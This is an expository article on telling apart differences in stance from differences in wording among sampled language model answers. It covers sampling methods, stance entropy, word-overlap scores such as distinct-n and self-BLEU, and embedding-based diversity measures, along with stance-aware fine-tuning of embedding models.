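# Measuring whether sampled language model answers differ in stance or only in wording

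## What does it mean for sampled answers to differ in stance?

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time and usually picks each piece partly at random, so someone who asks it the same question ten times will tend to get ten different answers. On a contested question, such as whether voting should be compulsory, those answers may differ only in wording, or some may support the proposal while others oppose it. Researchers call the position that a text takes on a proposal its stance.

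How varied a set of answers looks depends on what one measures. In *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025) examined 188 papers that measured diversity and found about 80 measures under more than 100 names. In 119 of those papers, the researchers measured properties of the text itself: its words, word sequences, syntax and sentence meanings. A set of answers can score high on measures of wording even if every answer takes the same side.

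### How one prompt produces many answers

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the answer so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token, appends it, and repeats the step until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

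Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, so a token sampled early can affect the rest of the answer. An answer that happens to open with "No" will usually go on to argue against the proposal.

Temperature is the best-known control over the draw. Before there are any probabilities, the model computes a raw score $u_v$, the logit, for each token $v$. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the standard formula, which divides the logits by the temperature $t$ and then turns them into probabilities:

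$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(u_v/t)}{\sum_w \exp(u_w/t)}$$

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, print the formula with multiplication in place of division. That must be a slip, since it would reverse the effect that they themselves describe.)

In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) show how much a higher temperature can flatten a model's next-token probabilities. Their prompt describes a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something, and the model has to supply the next word. The token "light" has a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 but 34.4% at temperature 3, where most of the rest goes to a long tail of tokens that are individually improbable and often absurd. Holtzman and colleagues blamed this tail for the incoherent text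 they got when sampling from the full distribution.

Truncation samplers cut the tail off. At every step they keep an allowed set $A$ of tokens, discard the others, and rescale what remains so that it sums to one. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write the general form as

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{w \in A} p(w)} \ \text{ if } v \in A, \qquad q(v) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

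The four common rules differ only in how they choose $A$.

- Top-k sampling, which Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, used with $k = 10$, keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens: $A = \{v : \text{rank}(v) \le k\}$.
- Top-p or nucleus sampling, from Holtzman and colleagues, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$: $A$ is the smallest set with $\sum_{v \in A} p(v) \ge p$.
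- Epsilon sampling, from Hewitt and colleagues, keeps every token above a fixed probability: $A = \{v : p(v) > \varepsilon\}$.
- Min-p sampling, from Nguyen and colleagues, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's: $A = \{v : p(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \cdot \max_w p(w)\}$.

A fixed floor can leave $A$ empty when the distribution is very flat. The sampler then takes the most probable token, in the version of the rules given in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026).

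Top-p and min-p can give very different results on the same distribution. In the rainbow example at temperature 3, top-p raises "light" only from 34.4% to 38.2%, because it must keep many unlikely tokens to reach its quota. Min-p keeps only two tokens, "light" at 80.9% and "sunlight" at 19.1%. These figures are consistent with a min-p base of 0.1, which would set the threshold at 3.44%, just above the next token, "water", at 3.4%. Temperature is applied before the cut here. At temperature 1, the same base would set the threshold at 9.83%, which would also remove "sunlight", at 1.3%.

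Top-p can also cut too much. According to Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after a document that begins with "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 discards every other continuation. Epsilon sampling has trouble when many tokens are plausible. After "The", top-p keeps more than ten thousand GPT-2 tokens, and epsilon sampling would need to set its fixed probability floor impractically low to keep as many.

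All four rules use only the probabilities of individual tokens, but whether a rule keeps a token such as "not" can decide which side an answer takes.

### Four levels of difference

Two answers to "Should voting be compulsory?" can differ in wording, in content, in the reasons they give, or in stance. Each pair in the table differs in the way named in the left column.

| Level | One answer | Another answer |
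|---|---|---|
| Wording | Voting should be compulsory. | The law should oblige citizens to vote. |
| Content | Require voting, and fine people who stay away. | Require voting, and hold elections on a Sunday. |
| Reasons | Require voting, because turnout matters. | Require voting, because shared duties are fair. |
| Stance | Voting should be compulsory. | Voting should not be compulsory. |

Content means whatever the answer brings up, such as facts, proposals or aspects of the subject. Reasons are the part of the content that supports the position. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) makes a similar distinction between opinions, which describe what people think, and arguments, which explain why they think it. The levels are only loosely connected. One person may want compulsory voting because it would bring uninterested people to the polls, and another may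 oppose it for the same reason. In the table, the two answers that disagree are also the pair with the most similar wording.

Two sets of texts can support a proposition at similar rates but differ widely in how varied their arguments are. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 debates in the *New York Times* with essays by five language models on the same questions. In the 97 debates with two clear sides, 56.1% of the models' essays and 49.7% of the human essays supported the proposition. Among the human essays, 65.3% had a main argument that no other writer in a same-sized sample shared, compared with only 3.4% of the models' representative arguments.

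Those stance shares pool all the debates, though, so they can't show whether repeated answers to the same question differ in stance. A model that always supported the proposition in 56 of 100 debates and always opposed it in the other 44 would appear balanced, even though its stance never varied within a debate. Detecting that variation requires counting stances separately for each question.

Answers can also vary in content while expressing the same overall view. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares generated and human book reviews by the aspects of a book they mention and the perspectives those aspects combine to form. The generated reviews represented the aspects adequately, but they often fell into only one or two groups of perspectives. Human reviews covered 97.6% of the groups on average, compared with 35.9% for GPT 4.1. Raising the temperature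 to 1.5 increased GPT 4.1's coverage to 40.8% and that of the four other models by 0.6 to 8.2 percentage points. These perspectives are broader than stances for and against a proposition, so the result does not apply directly to stance, but it gives some reason to doubt that a higher temperature adds many new points of view.

### Stance and target

A stance is always toward something, which researchers call the target. According to Daffara and colleagues, a target may be a person or other entity, a policy, an event or a claim. In the voting example, the target is the proposition "voting should be compulsory". The usual stance labels are "for", "against" and "neutral". Some schemes add a label for mixed answers or grades of strength.

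A stance label applies to a text and a target together, so the same text can have different labels for different targets. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of a tweet that calls the pregnant "more than walking incubators" and insists on their rights. The tweet is in favour of the target "legalization of abortion" and against the target "pro-life movement".

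The answer "Everyone ought to vote, but the state should not force anyone" is for the claim "citizens have a duty to vote" and against the claim "voting should be compulsory." It gives no evidence of a stance on "the voting age should be sixteen." A researcher therefore has to choose the target claim before labelling any answers, and two researchers who choose slightly different targets can get opposite results from the same set of answers.

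Unlike a yes-or-no question, an open question, such as how a country might raise turnout, doesn't specify a target for answers to support or oppose. About half of the debates that Kim and colleagues used (98 of 195) were open questions, with no support and oppose sides to label. One option is to choose several targets in advance and label each answer's stance toward all of them. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) calls this multi-target stance detection.

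Stance also differs from tone. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy.

The neutral label can cover both an answer that presents each side without choosing one and an answer that contains no clue to its position, such as an explanation of how polling stations work. Mohammad and colleagues offered their annotators both options, found that under 1% of the tweets were truly neutral, and merged the two into one category, "neither". Tweets are a poor guide to language model answers here, since a model can easily produce a paragraph of considerations on both sides. Merging the categories would make such an answer indistinguishable from one that gives no clue to its position.

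### From labels to a number

Two small sets of answers to "Should voting be compulsory?" make the difference between wording and stance concrete.

| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| Yes, everyone ought to vote. | Voting should be compulsory. |
| Turnout matters, so require it. | Voting should be compulsory. |
| Compulsory voting is fair. | Voting should not be compulsory. |
| The law should oblige citizens to cast ballots. | Voting should not be compulsory. |

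All four answers in set A are for the proposition. "Yes, everyone ought to vote" counts as for only because of the question it answers. Without the question and the "Yes", it could just as well come from someone who believes in a moral duty to vote but rejects any law requiring it. Set B has two answers for and two against.

Shannon entropy turns such a tally into a single number. If a share $p_i$ of the answers carries label $i$, the entropy is

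$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where labels that never occur contribute nothing. Applied to stance labels it is the stance entropy. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. In set A one label has a share of 1, and since $\log_2 1 = 0$ the stance entropy is 0 bits. In set B two labels have a share of one half each, which gives $-(0.5 \times -1) - (0.5 \times -1) = 1$ bit.

Entropy is easier to picture as an effective number, $2^H$, which is the number of equally common categories that would give the same entropy in bits. Set A has $2^0 = 1$ effective stance and set B has $2^1 = 2$. An uneven split between two stances falls in between. For example, three answers for and one against give 0.81 bits, or about 1.75 effective stances. Estève and colleagues use natural logarithms, which would give set B an entropy of 0.69, but its effective number is still 2 because the base is then $e$ instead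 of 2.

The formula works with any set of categories. If each distinct sentence is a category, set A has four categories, an entropy of 2 bits and an effective number of 4, while set B has two categories, an entropy of 1 bit and an effective number of 2. Set A is therefore more diverse by this count, although set B is more diverse when the categories are stances. Word-overlap scores and groupings by meaning amount to other choices of what to count.

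Estève and colleagues separate diversity into three components: the number of categories, how evenly the elements are spread across them, and how far apart the categories are. Stance entropy reflects the first two but, by design, ignores distance. Two answers in favor and two neutral answers score 1 bit, the same as set B, although none of the four answers expresses opposition. The score also depends on the choice of labels. Kim and colleagues used five grades from strong opposition to strong support. On that scale, a set of two strongly supportive and two weakly supportive answers scores 1 bit, but it would score 0 if the only labels were for and against.

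### Spread and match

The distinction between wording and stance matters most to people who sample many answers to survey viewpoints, such as a social scientist who uses model outputs as stand-ins for respondents or a writer who wants to know the objections to a proposal. *More Is Not More* (2026), which deals with opinion diversity in language model simulations, notes that spread over meanings signals model uncertainty on a factual question but would reflect several reasonable viewpoints on an open one. The interpretation for open questions holds only if the groups being counted are different viewpoints. A user who judged set A by its phrasing might report four opinions on compulsory voting when the model had produced one.

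Comparing model answers with people's answers by word use also carries this risk. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares model answers with those of human consumers using vocabulary entropy, among other measures, and human answers scored highest on the sentence-completion tasks. This shows that people spread their word use more evenly, but not whether they disagreed more, since many customers can make the same complaint about price in different words.

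The spread of a set of answers is also separate from how well the answers match a population's opinions. Stance entropy measures spread and is calculated from the answers alone. Measuring the match requires data on the population and a measure that compares two distributions, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Suppose that 70% of a country's citizens favour compulsory voting and 30% oppose it, while 30% of a model's answers favour it and 70% oppose it. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.88 bits and an effective number of 1.84, even though most citizens favour compulsory voting and most of the model's answers oppose it. Set B would match a population only if that population were evenly divided.

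*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two of the tests built for this question. Overton-Bench uses human judgements to check how many viewpoints a model's output represents. PluralEval extracts individual opinions from crowd discussions, clusters them, and checks which clusters a model's answers express.

Kim and colleagues found that a model's arguments can be more varied than those of human writers and still miss many of the arguments the humans make. When they told each model to write a set of essays as varied as possible, 82% of the main arguments from Google's Gemini were unique within their debate, compared with 65.3% for human writers. Gemini still covered only about 55% of the distinct arguments that the human writers had made, the best result of the five models.

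## What do word-overlap scores measure?

The easiest way to compare sampled answers is to count the words and phrases they share, which requires no second model or human reader. Researchers still use such counts often. In the survey by Estève and colleagues, 43 of the 188 papers used some ratio of distinct words or phrases to total words or phrases. The usual unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words, so "should be compulsory" is a 3-gram that contains two 2-grams.

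### Distinct-n and self-BLEU

Distinct-n pools the answers in a set and divides the number of different n-grams, $N$, by the total number of n-grams, $C$:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{N}{C}$$

A distinct-n score of 1 means that no n-gram occurs twice. Set A's four answers all favour compulsory voting. Ignoring case and punctuation, they have 21 different words among 22, because only "to" repeats, so their distinct-1 is 0.95. Set B has two answers for and two against, but only 5 different words among 18, so its distinct-1 is 0.28. Stance entropy, by contrast, is higher for Set B.

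Distinct-1 changes little when answers change stance. Deleting "not" from set B makes all four answers read "Voting should be compulsory", which lowers stance entropy from 1 bit to 0 but distinct-1 only from 0.28 to 0.25.

The other common score, self-BLEU, comes from *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), a platform for testing text generators. It reuses BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures what share of a text's n-grams also occur in one or more reference texts. BLEU combines the shares for several n-gram lengths and penalises texts that are too short. The score is normally zero if any of the shares is zero. Self-BLEU scores each answer using all the others as references, then averages the results. A high self-BLEU means the answers resemble each other.

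Self-BLEU runs from 0 for the most diverse sets to 1 for the least diverse. Every answer in set B has an exact copy in the set, so set B scores 1. No two answers in set A share a pair of consecutive words, so set A scores 0 on any version that counts word pairs, unless the software smooths zero counts.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable, even when they have the same name. Estève and colleagues found papers that divide the number of distinct n-grams by the number of words instead of the total number of n-grams, and others that report the count as "Dist-n" without dividing it. Self-BLEU may also mean the average BLEU score over pairs of answers, which differs from Zhu and colleagues' definition.

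### The decoding test and the content test

To test whether a metric such as a word-overlap score measures diversity, Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, proposed producing sets of texts whose diversity is known in advance and checking whether the metric recovers it. They measured success by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the metric puts the sets in the correct order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the correct one.

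Their decoding test uses sampling temperature as the known quantity. They varied it over 100 values from 0.2 to 1.2 and sampled sets of ten responses from language models on three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word prompt. A metric does well if it rises with temperature.

In the content test, crowd workers wrote five responses to the same context, making them as different in content and structure as they could. They then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times, changing the form but keeping the content. For the context "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one worker's rephrasings included "Not much" and "Very little, it was uneventful". A metric does well if it separates the 100 varied sets from the 100 rephrased sets collected for each task.

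The metrics included distinct-n (averaged over n from 1 to 5), a second n-gram score, and three neural scores that estimate how similar two sentences are in meaning. Other crowd workers rated each set's diversity from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set. Each cell gives the correlations for stories, replies and prompts, in that order.

| Metric | Decoding test | Content test |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.57, 0.34, 0.33 |
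| N-gram cosine similarity | 0.71, 0.89, 0.87 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.36 |
| BERT-STS (neural) | 0.64, 0.81, 0.84 | 0.60, 0.46, 0.65 |
| Sentence-BERT (neural) | 0.65, 0.80, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.59, 0.68 |
| BERTScore (neural) | 0.69, 0.87, 0.88 | 0.59, 0.49, 0.40 |
| Human raters | 0.69, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.63, 0.78 |

Distinct-n matches or beats every other metric at tracking temperature, but is worst or nearly worst at detecting differences in content. The two columns have different maximum scores because the content test has only two levels of diversity. A metric that separated two equal classes perfectly, without ties, would reach a Spearman correlation of only about 0.87, so the human score of 0.85 on stories is close to perfect. Classification accuracy is easier to interpret. With the best possible cut-off, distinct-n sorts 77%, 67% and 68% of the sets correctly, compared with 95%, 81% and 89%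 for human raters and 50% for guessing.

Some of distinct-n's success even here may come from word variety, since people who say different things also tend to use different words. Tevet and Berant controlled for this in a harder 3,000-set subset of McDiv, a collection of 6,000 sets made by the content test's method. They sorted the sets by distinct-n, cut the list into groups of 40, and drew equal numbers of varied and rephrased sets from each group. This sampling forces distinct-n's correlation to zero, so the zero isn't evidence against distinct-n, but the subset can show whether another metric detects anything beyond word variety. Sentence-BERT's correlations on the subset were 0.53 to 0.73, and human raters' were 0.70 to 0.84 on samples of 200 sets.

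### What a correlation with temperature can prove

Suppose a researcher chooses distinct-n because it rises reliably with temperature, then finds that a higher temperature or a looser truncation rule raises distinct-n, and concludes that the model's answers now express more viewpoints. This argument is circular. The researcher chose the metric because it responds to the sampler, so a higher score can't show what kind of diversity the sampler added. To show that, the researcher needs a metric that has been checked against differences in content or, for a claim about viewpoints, differences in stance.

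Tevet and Berant drew the stronger conclusion that temperature mostly changes the form of a text and not its meaning. They reasoned that human raters, who are best at detecting content, follow temperature less closely than n-gram scores do. This is suggestive, but two of their other results weaken it. On Reddit replies, the linear correlation with temperature is higher for human raters (0.77) than for n-gram cosine similarity (0.60), because the n-gram score is already high at low temperatures. When raters compared two sets instead of scoring one at a time, they picked the higher-temperature set 88% to 90% of the time, about as often as distinct-n did.

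Tests on newer models provide some independent support. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) had six models of roughly 7 billion parameters write stories at different temperatures. Word variety rose with temperature, while an embedding-based measure of variety in meaning showed no consistent trend. Across their benchmark, the two kinds of variety were weakly negatively correlated (−0.14). However, they took one output from each of many prompts, so their result describes variety across stories and is only indirect evidence about repeated answers to one question.

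Neither study tested stance. The varied sets in McDiv contain different story endings and replies, and nobody labelled them as for or against anything. The same design would work for stance. Writers could produce sets with a known split of positions on compulsory voting, some sets in near-identical wording and others in very different wording, and a metric would pass if it recovered the split. Tevet and Berant sketched something similar for sentiment in film reviews.

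### Short answers score higher

Distinct-n also depends on the length of the text. Every added word raises the total word count, but only a word that has not appeared before raises the number of different words, and after a few sentences most words have already appeared. Adding "Voting should be optional" to set B adds a new word, yet distinct-1 falls from 5/18 (0.278) to 6/22 (0.273). A sampler that makes a model stop earlier can therefore raise distinct-n without changing anything else about its answers.

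Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, showed that the score drops sharply with length even when all the words come from one fixed distribution. Their correction, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), replaces the total number of words with the number of different words one would expect from random drawing. If $V$ words are equally likely, the chance that $C$ draws all miss a given word is $((V-1)/V)^C$, so the expected number of different words is $V$ times one minus that chance:

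$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

In a comparison of ten dialogue systems on two datasets, EAD agreed with human ratings better than distinct-1 did on both. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.62 for EAD and 0.42 for distinct-1. On film subtitles, the difference was much smaller, with 0.65 for EAD and 0.62 for distinct-1. The raters were instructed to judge "lexical diversity", so these correlations support EAD as a measure of vocabulary but don't show whether it measures differences in content.

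The correction also has little effect on small sets of answers sampled from one prompt. Ten answers of 200 words contain 2,000 words. With $V = 30{,}522$, a vocabulary size that Liu and colleagues recommend, the expected number of different words is about 1,936, so EAD is only 3% higher than distinct-1. Real answers repeat "the" and "of" much sooner than random draws from 30,522 equally likely words would repeat anything. For longer n-grams, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) raises the vocabulary size to the power $n$, which removes even the 3% difference because there are then hundreds of millions of possible word pairs.

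Comparing equal amounts of text is a more direct remedy. Guo and colleagues always computed their ratio on a random sample of 40,000 n-grams, and the same method works on a smaller scale by drawing an equal number of n-grams from each set of answers. The sets should also contain the same number of answers, because each extra answer is another reference that can contain matching n-grams, which tends to raise self-BLEU.

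### Incoherent text scores higher too

An untrained model can score very high on lexical diversity. Guo and colleagues tracked OLMo through its training and found that its lexical diversity was exceptionally high at the very start, when it was producing random tokens, and fell sharply once training began.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, measured the effect by deliberately damaging texts. They started with sets of four sentences that GPT-4-turbo had written about the same everyday concepts. In one version they made three of the four sentences paraphrases of each other, and in another they randomly shuffled the words of every sentence. Self-BLEU is subtracted from 1 here so that a higher value means more diversity on both scores.

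| Version of the set | Distinct-4 | 1 − self-BLEU-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Three of four say the same thing | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Words shuffled at random | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Losing half of the different messages cost the set 0.03 on distinct-4, and turning it into gibberish gained it 0.07. (Distinct-1 would not have moved, since shuffling leaves the words themselves unchanged.)

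Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge which of two sets was more diverse, and counted how often each metric agreed. Self-BLEU-3 agreed on 73.5% of the pairs of coherent sets but on only 27.6% of the pairs of incoherent ones, much worse than guessing. Distinct-4 was mediocre on both, at 61.7% and 65.9%. They told GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity, which partly explains self-BLEU's low figure. But excluding nonsense is right when looking for viewpoints, because a scrambled sentence takes no position.

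Incoherence matters for samplers because temperature and truncation control how many improbable tokens get into an answer. In one of Tevet and Berant's examples, a model ending a story about a house fire mostly repeated "It was a fire" at temperature 0.25. At temperature 1.1, its endings included "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." The incoherent ending raises distinct-n, so a truncation rule that prevented it would appear to reduce diversity.

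### What the scores are good for

Word-overlap scores can detect repetition. Zhu and colleagues designed self-BLEU to catch mode collapse, a failure in which a text generator produces only one text or a few very similar ones. With n-grams up to length 4, self-BLEU was 0.85 for one such generator and 0.58 for a model with ordinary training. However, the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) mentions work that found self-BLEU weak at detecting mode collapse.

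Exact duplicates also limit stance diversity. If a labeller gives each text one stance, identical answers get identical labels, so ten samples that consist of two different texts can contain at most two stances. The stance entropy of a set therefore cannot exceed the entropy of its distinct texts. Set B reaches this limit, while set A is far below it because it has four different texts but only one stance.

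Later work has mostly kept the counts and added other measures. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that file compression captures much the same information as the slower n-gram overlap scores, and recommends reporting the compression ratio, the repetition of long n-grams, and self-BLEU together. The compression ratio is the texts' original length divided by their compressed length, so a high ratio means a lot of repeated text. All three measures are good at detecting stock phrases and templates. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, recommend replacing word overlap with embedding-based scores, at least for the kind of sentences they tested.

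Some recent papers accurately describe word-overlap scores as measures of wording. *Beyond Surface Alignment* samples ten outputs per prompt and lists distinct-n, EAD and self-BLEU as lexical metrics, and *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) presents EAD as a measure of lexical richness. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) defines diversity as the variety of the arguments a model gives in connection with a value, but measures it by compressing the text of those arguments. A model that made one argument in ten different phrasings would score well on that measure.

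## Can sentence embeddings tell agreement from disagreement?

In Tevet and Berant's content test, the automatic score that came closest to human raters used Sentence-BERT, an embedding model. Embedding models are neural networks that turn a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. They are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. "Voting should be compulsory" and "The law should oblige citizens to vote" share only the word "should", but a good embedding model gives them similar vectors.

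This makes embeddings better than word counts at recognising the same opinion in different words. They are much less reliable at telling opposite opinions apart when the wording is similar.

### From vectors to a diversity score

Researchers usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, or 0.04 here.

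The mean pairwise cosine distance of $n$ answers is the average over all pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(x_i, x_j)\bigr)$$

Ten answers form 45 pairs, and if their average similarity is 0.8, then $D$ is 0.2. It is hard to say whether 0.2 is a lot. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a score that turns the same similarities into an effective number of different items. It starts from a square matrix $K$ that holds the similarity of every answer to every other, with 1s on the diagonal. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ measure how much of the set lies along each of several independent directions. They add up to 1, so they can replace the label shares in the entropy formula:

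$$\text{Vendi Score} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

With two answers of similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$.

| Similarity | Cosine distance | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.22 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.85 and 0.15 | 1.53 |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 2.00 |

If an embedding model gives "Voting should be compulsory" and "Voting should not be compulsory" a similarity of 0.9, the Vendi Score counts them as 1.22 answers, although they take two opposite stances.

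The problem there comes from the similarities, not the formula. Friedman and Dieng let the user choose the similarity function. If it returned 1 for two answers with the same stance and 0 for any other pair, the eigenvalues would equal the stance shares, and the Vendi Score would equal the effective number of stances. Set B, with two answers for compulsory voting and two against, would score exactly 2. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds variants of the formula, some more sensitive to rare items and others to duplicates. A variant that is more sensitive to rare items could help reveal one dissenting answer among many, but only if the similarities already distinguish that answer from the others.

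### Why opposite answers land close together

Answers to the same question share its topic, much of its vocabulary and often a format. A 200-word answer about compulsory voting may state its position in only one sentence, while the rest covers turnout, fines and freedom, which both sides discuss. In *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) point out that standard embedding models give even the two short sentences in the title a high similarity, because both express an opinion of the same food. They warn that grouping tweets about abortion by embedding would put supporters and opponents of abortion rights together.

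Training encourages embedding models to match texts by subject, whichever side the texts take. Developers typically train these models on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a search query and a relevant document. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) describes and uses a common training rule that raises the similarity between the query and its document and lowers the similarity between the query and a batch of other documents. If those other documents are about other subjects, a model can do well by matching subjects alone, without learning which side a text takes.

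Negation also causes errors in the other direction. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research showing that embeddings often fail to capture that "I am not guilty" and "I am innocent" mean the same thing. Answers that share a position could therefore be measured as further apart because some of them express it with a negation.

### Retrieving one side of an argument

Sparacino and colleagues measured how often embedding models confuse the two sides. Their queries combined an instruction, such as "Find statements rejecting", with a claim, and each model ranked a collection of arguments by their cosine similarity to the query. Relative to a query for arguments against compulsory voting, a candidate document can be one of four kinds:

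- A positive argues against compulsory voting.
- A hard negative argues for compulsory voting, so it has the right topic and the wrong stance.
- A semi-hard negative argues against some other claim.
- An easy negative argues for some other claim.

They tested three models that accept instructions: BGE-Large, Instructor-XL and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. For each query, they examined as many top results as there were positives in the collection, so a perfect model would retrieve only positives. The table gives the average make-up of the results for 71 claims with 295 supporting and 303 attacking arguments.

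| Model | Positive | Hard negative | Semi-hard negative | Easy negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 41.9% | 38.1% | 11.2% | 8.7% |
| Instructor-XL | 53.1% | 45.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 59.7% | 39.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The two stronger models almost never retrieved an argument about the wrong claim, but 40% to 46% of their results took the wrong side. A model that matched claims perfectly and chose sides at random would get about 50% wrong. On a separate collection covering 750 claims, the three models retrieved hard negatives 33.5% to 41.1% of the time.

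Sparacino and colleagues deleted the stance word from the query and measured the change in similarity to check how much the word mattered. Deleting "rejecting" should make the query more similar to an argument on the wrong side. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the similarity to such arguments rose by only 0.036 on average.

Retrieval differs from comparing sampled answers because it matches an instruction and a claim with an argument, rather than one answer with another. But these models had instructions to attend to stance. A researcher who embeds ten answers and averages the distances between them usually gives no such instruction, so there is little reason to expect the distances to reflect stance any better.

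The preference for topic over stance does not come only from fitting each text into a single vector, which may be too small to hold both. Sparacino and colleagues tried a reranker, which avoids this limit by reading the query and the document together. It reduced the share of hard negatives only slightly, from 39.7% to 38.5%.

### Training a model to separate stances

Developers can train an embedding model to push opposite stances apart. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with arguments from Kialo, a debate website where users attach supporting and opposing arguments to a claim. Their data came from 5,631 discussions with 430,034 arguments. They put each discussion entirely in either the training set or the test set, so the test topics were new to the model.

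One of their training rules uses pairs of statements. If $D$ is the distance between the two vectors, and $y$ is 1 for a pair that agrees and 0 for a pair that disagrees, the penalty is

$$L = y\,D + (1-y)\,\max(m - D,\ 0)$$

where $m$ is a margin that the developer chooses. With a margin of 0.5, an opposing pair at distance 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.4, and training pushes the two apart until they are at least 0.5 from each other. An agreeing pair at distance 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.1, so training pulls it closer together. Another rule uses triplets. It requires a claim to be closer to an argument for it than to an argument against it, again by at least the margin.

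Ghafouri and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model was more useful for opinion mining and stance detection than an ordinary one. Moderate margins worked best. Fine-tuning can make a model lose earlier abilities, in this case recognising that two texts are about the same thing. They found that training a small set of added weights, instead of the whole model, minimised this loss.

They also removed training pairs such as "Abortion is murder" and "I disagree", because the second statement has no stance without the first. Some sampled answers, like "Yes, everyone ought to vote" in set A, also depend on the question. Even a stance-aware model may misplace them unless the researcher has rewritten them as full statements.

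The gains that Sparacino and colleagues got from fine-tuning were large. They trained on queries paired with one positive and one hard negative.

| Model | Hard negatives before | Hard negatives after |
|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 38.1% | 8.8% |
| Instructor-XL | 45.9% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 39.7% | 2.0% |

On the collection of 750 claims, the rate for Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from 33.5% to 3.9%. So an embedding can represent stance, and the ordinary models fail largely because of how developers train them.

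After this training, the models began to retrieve arguments with the right stance toward the wrong claim, which Sparacino and colleagues call topical collapse. On arguments written by GPT-5, the share of these semi-hard negatives among Qwen3-Embedding-8B's results rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. To counter this, the researchers trained on a mixture of all three kinds of negative and replaced half of the hard negatives with synthetic ones. A language model produced these by rewriting supporting arguments in nearly the same words so that they opposed the claim, usually by accepting the fact and denying the conclusion. For example, "Compulsory voting raises turnout, which strengthens democracy" might become "Compulsory voting raises turnout, which does not strengthen democracy." The rewritten pairs shared 59% of their words, compared with 9% for ordinary pairs, so the embedding models could not rely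 on differences in vocabulary.

This gave the best overall results for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, but for BGE-Large it raised the hard negatives on the 750 claims from 12.4% to 23.2%, possibly because the smaller model lacks the capacity to represent topic and stance at once.

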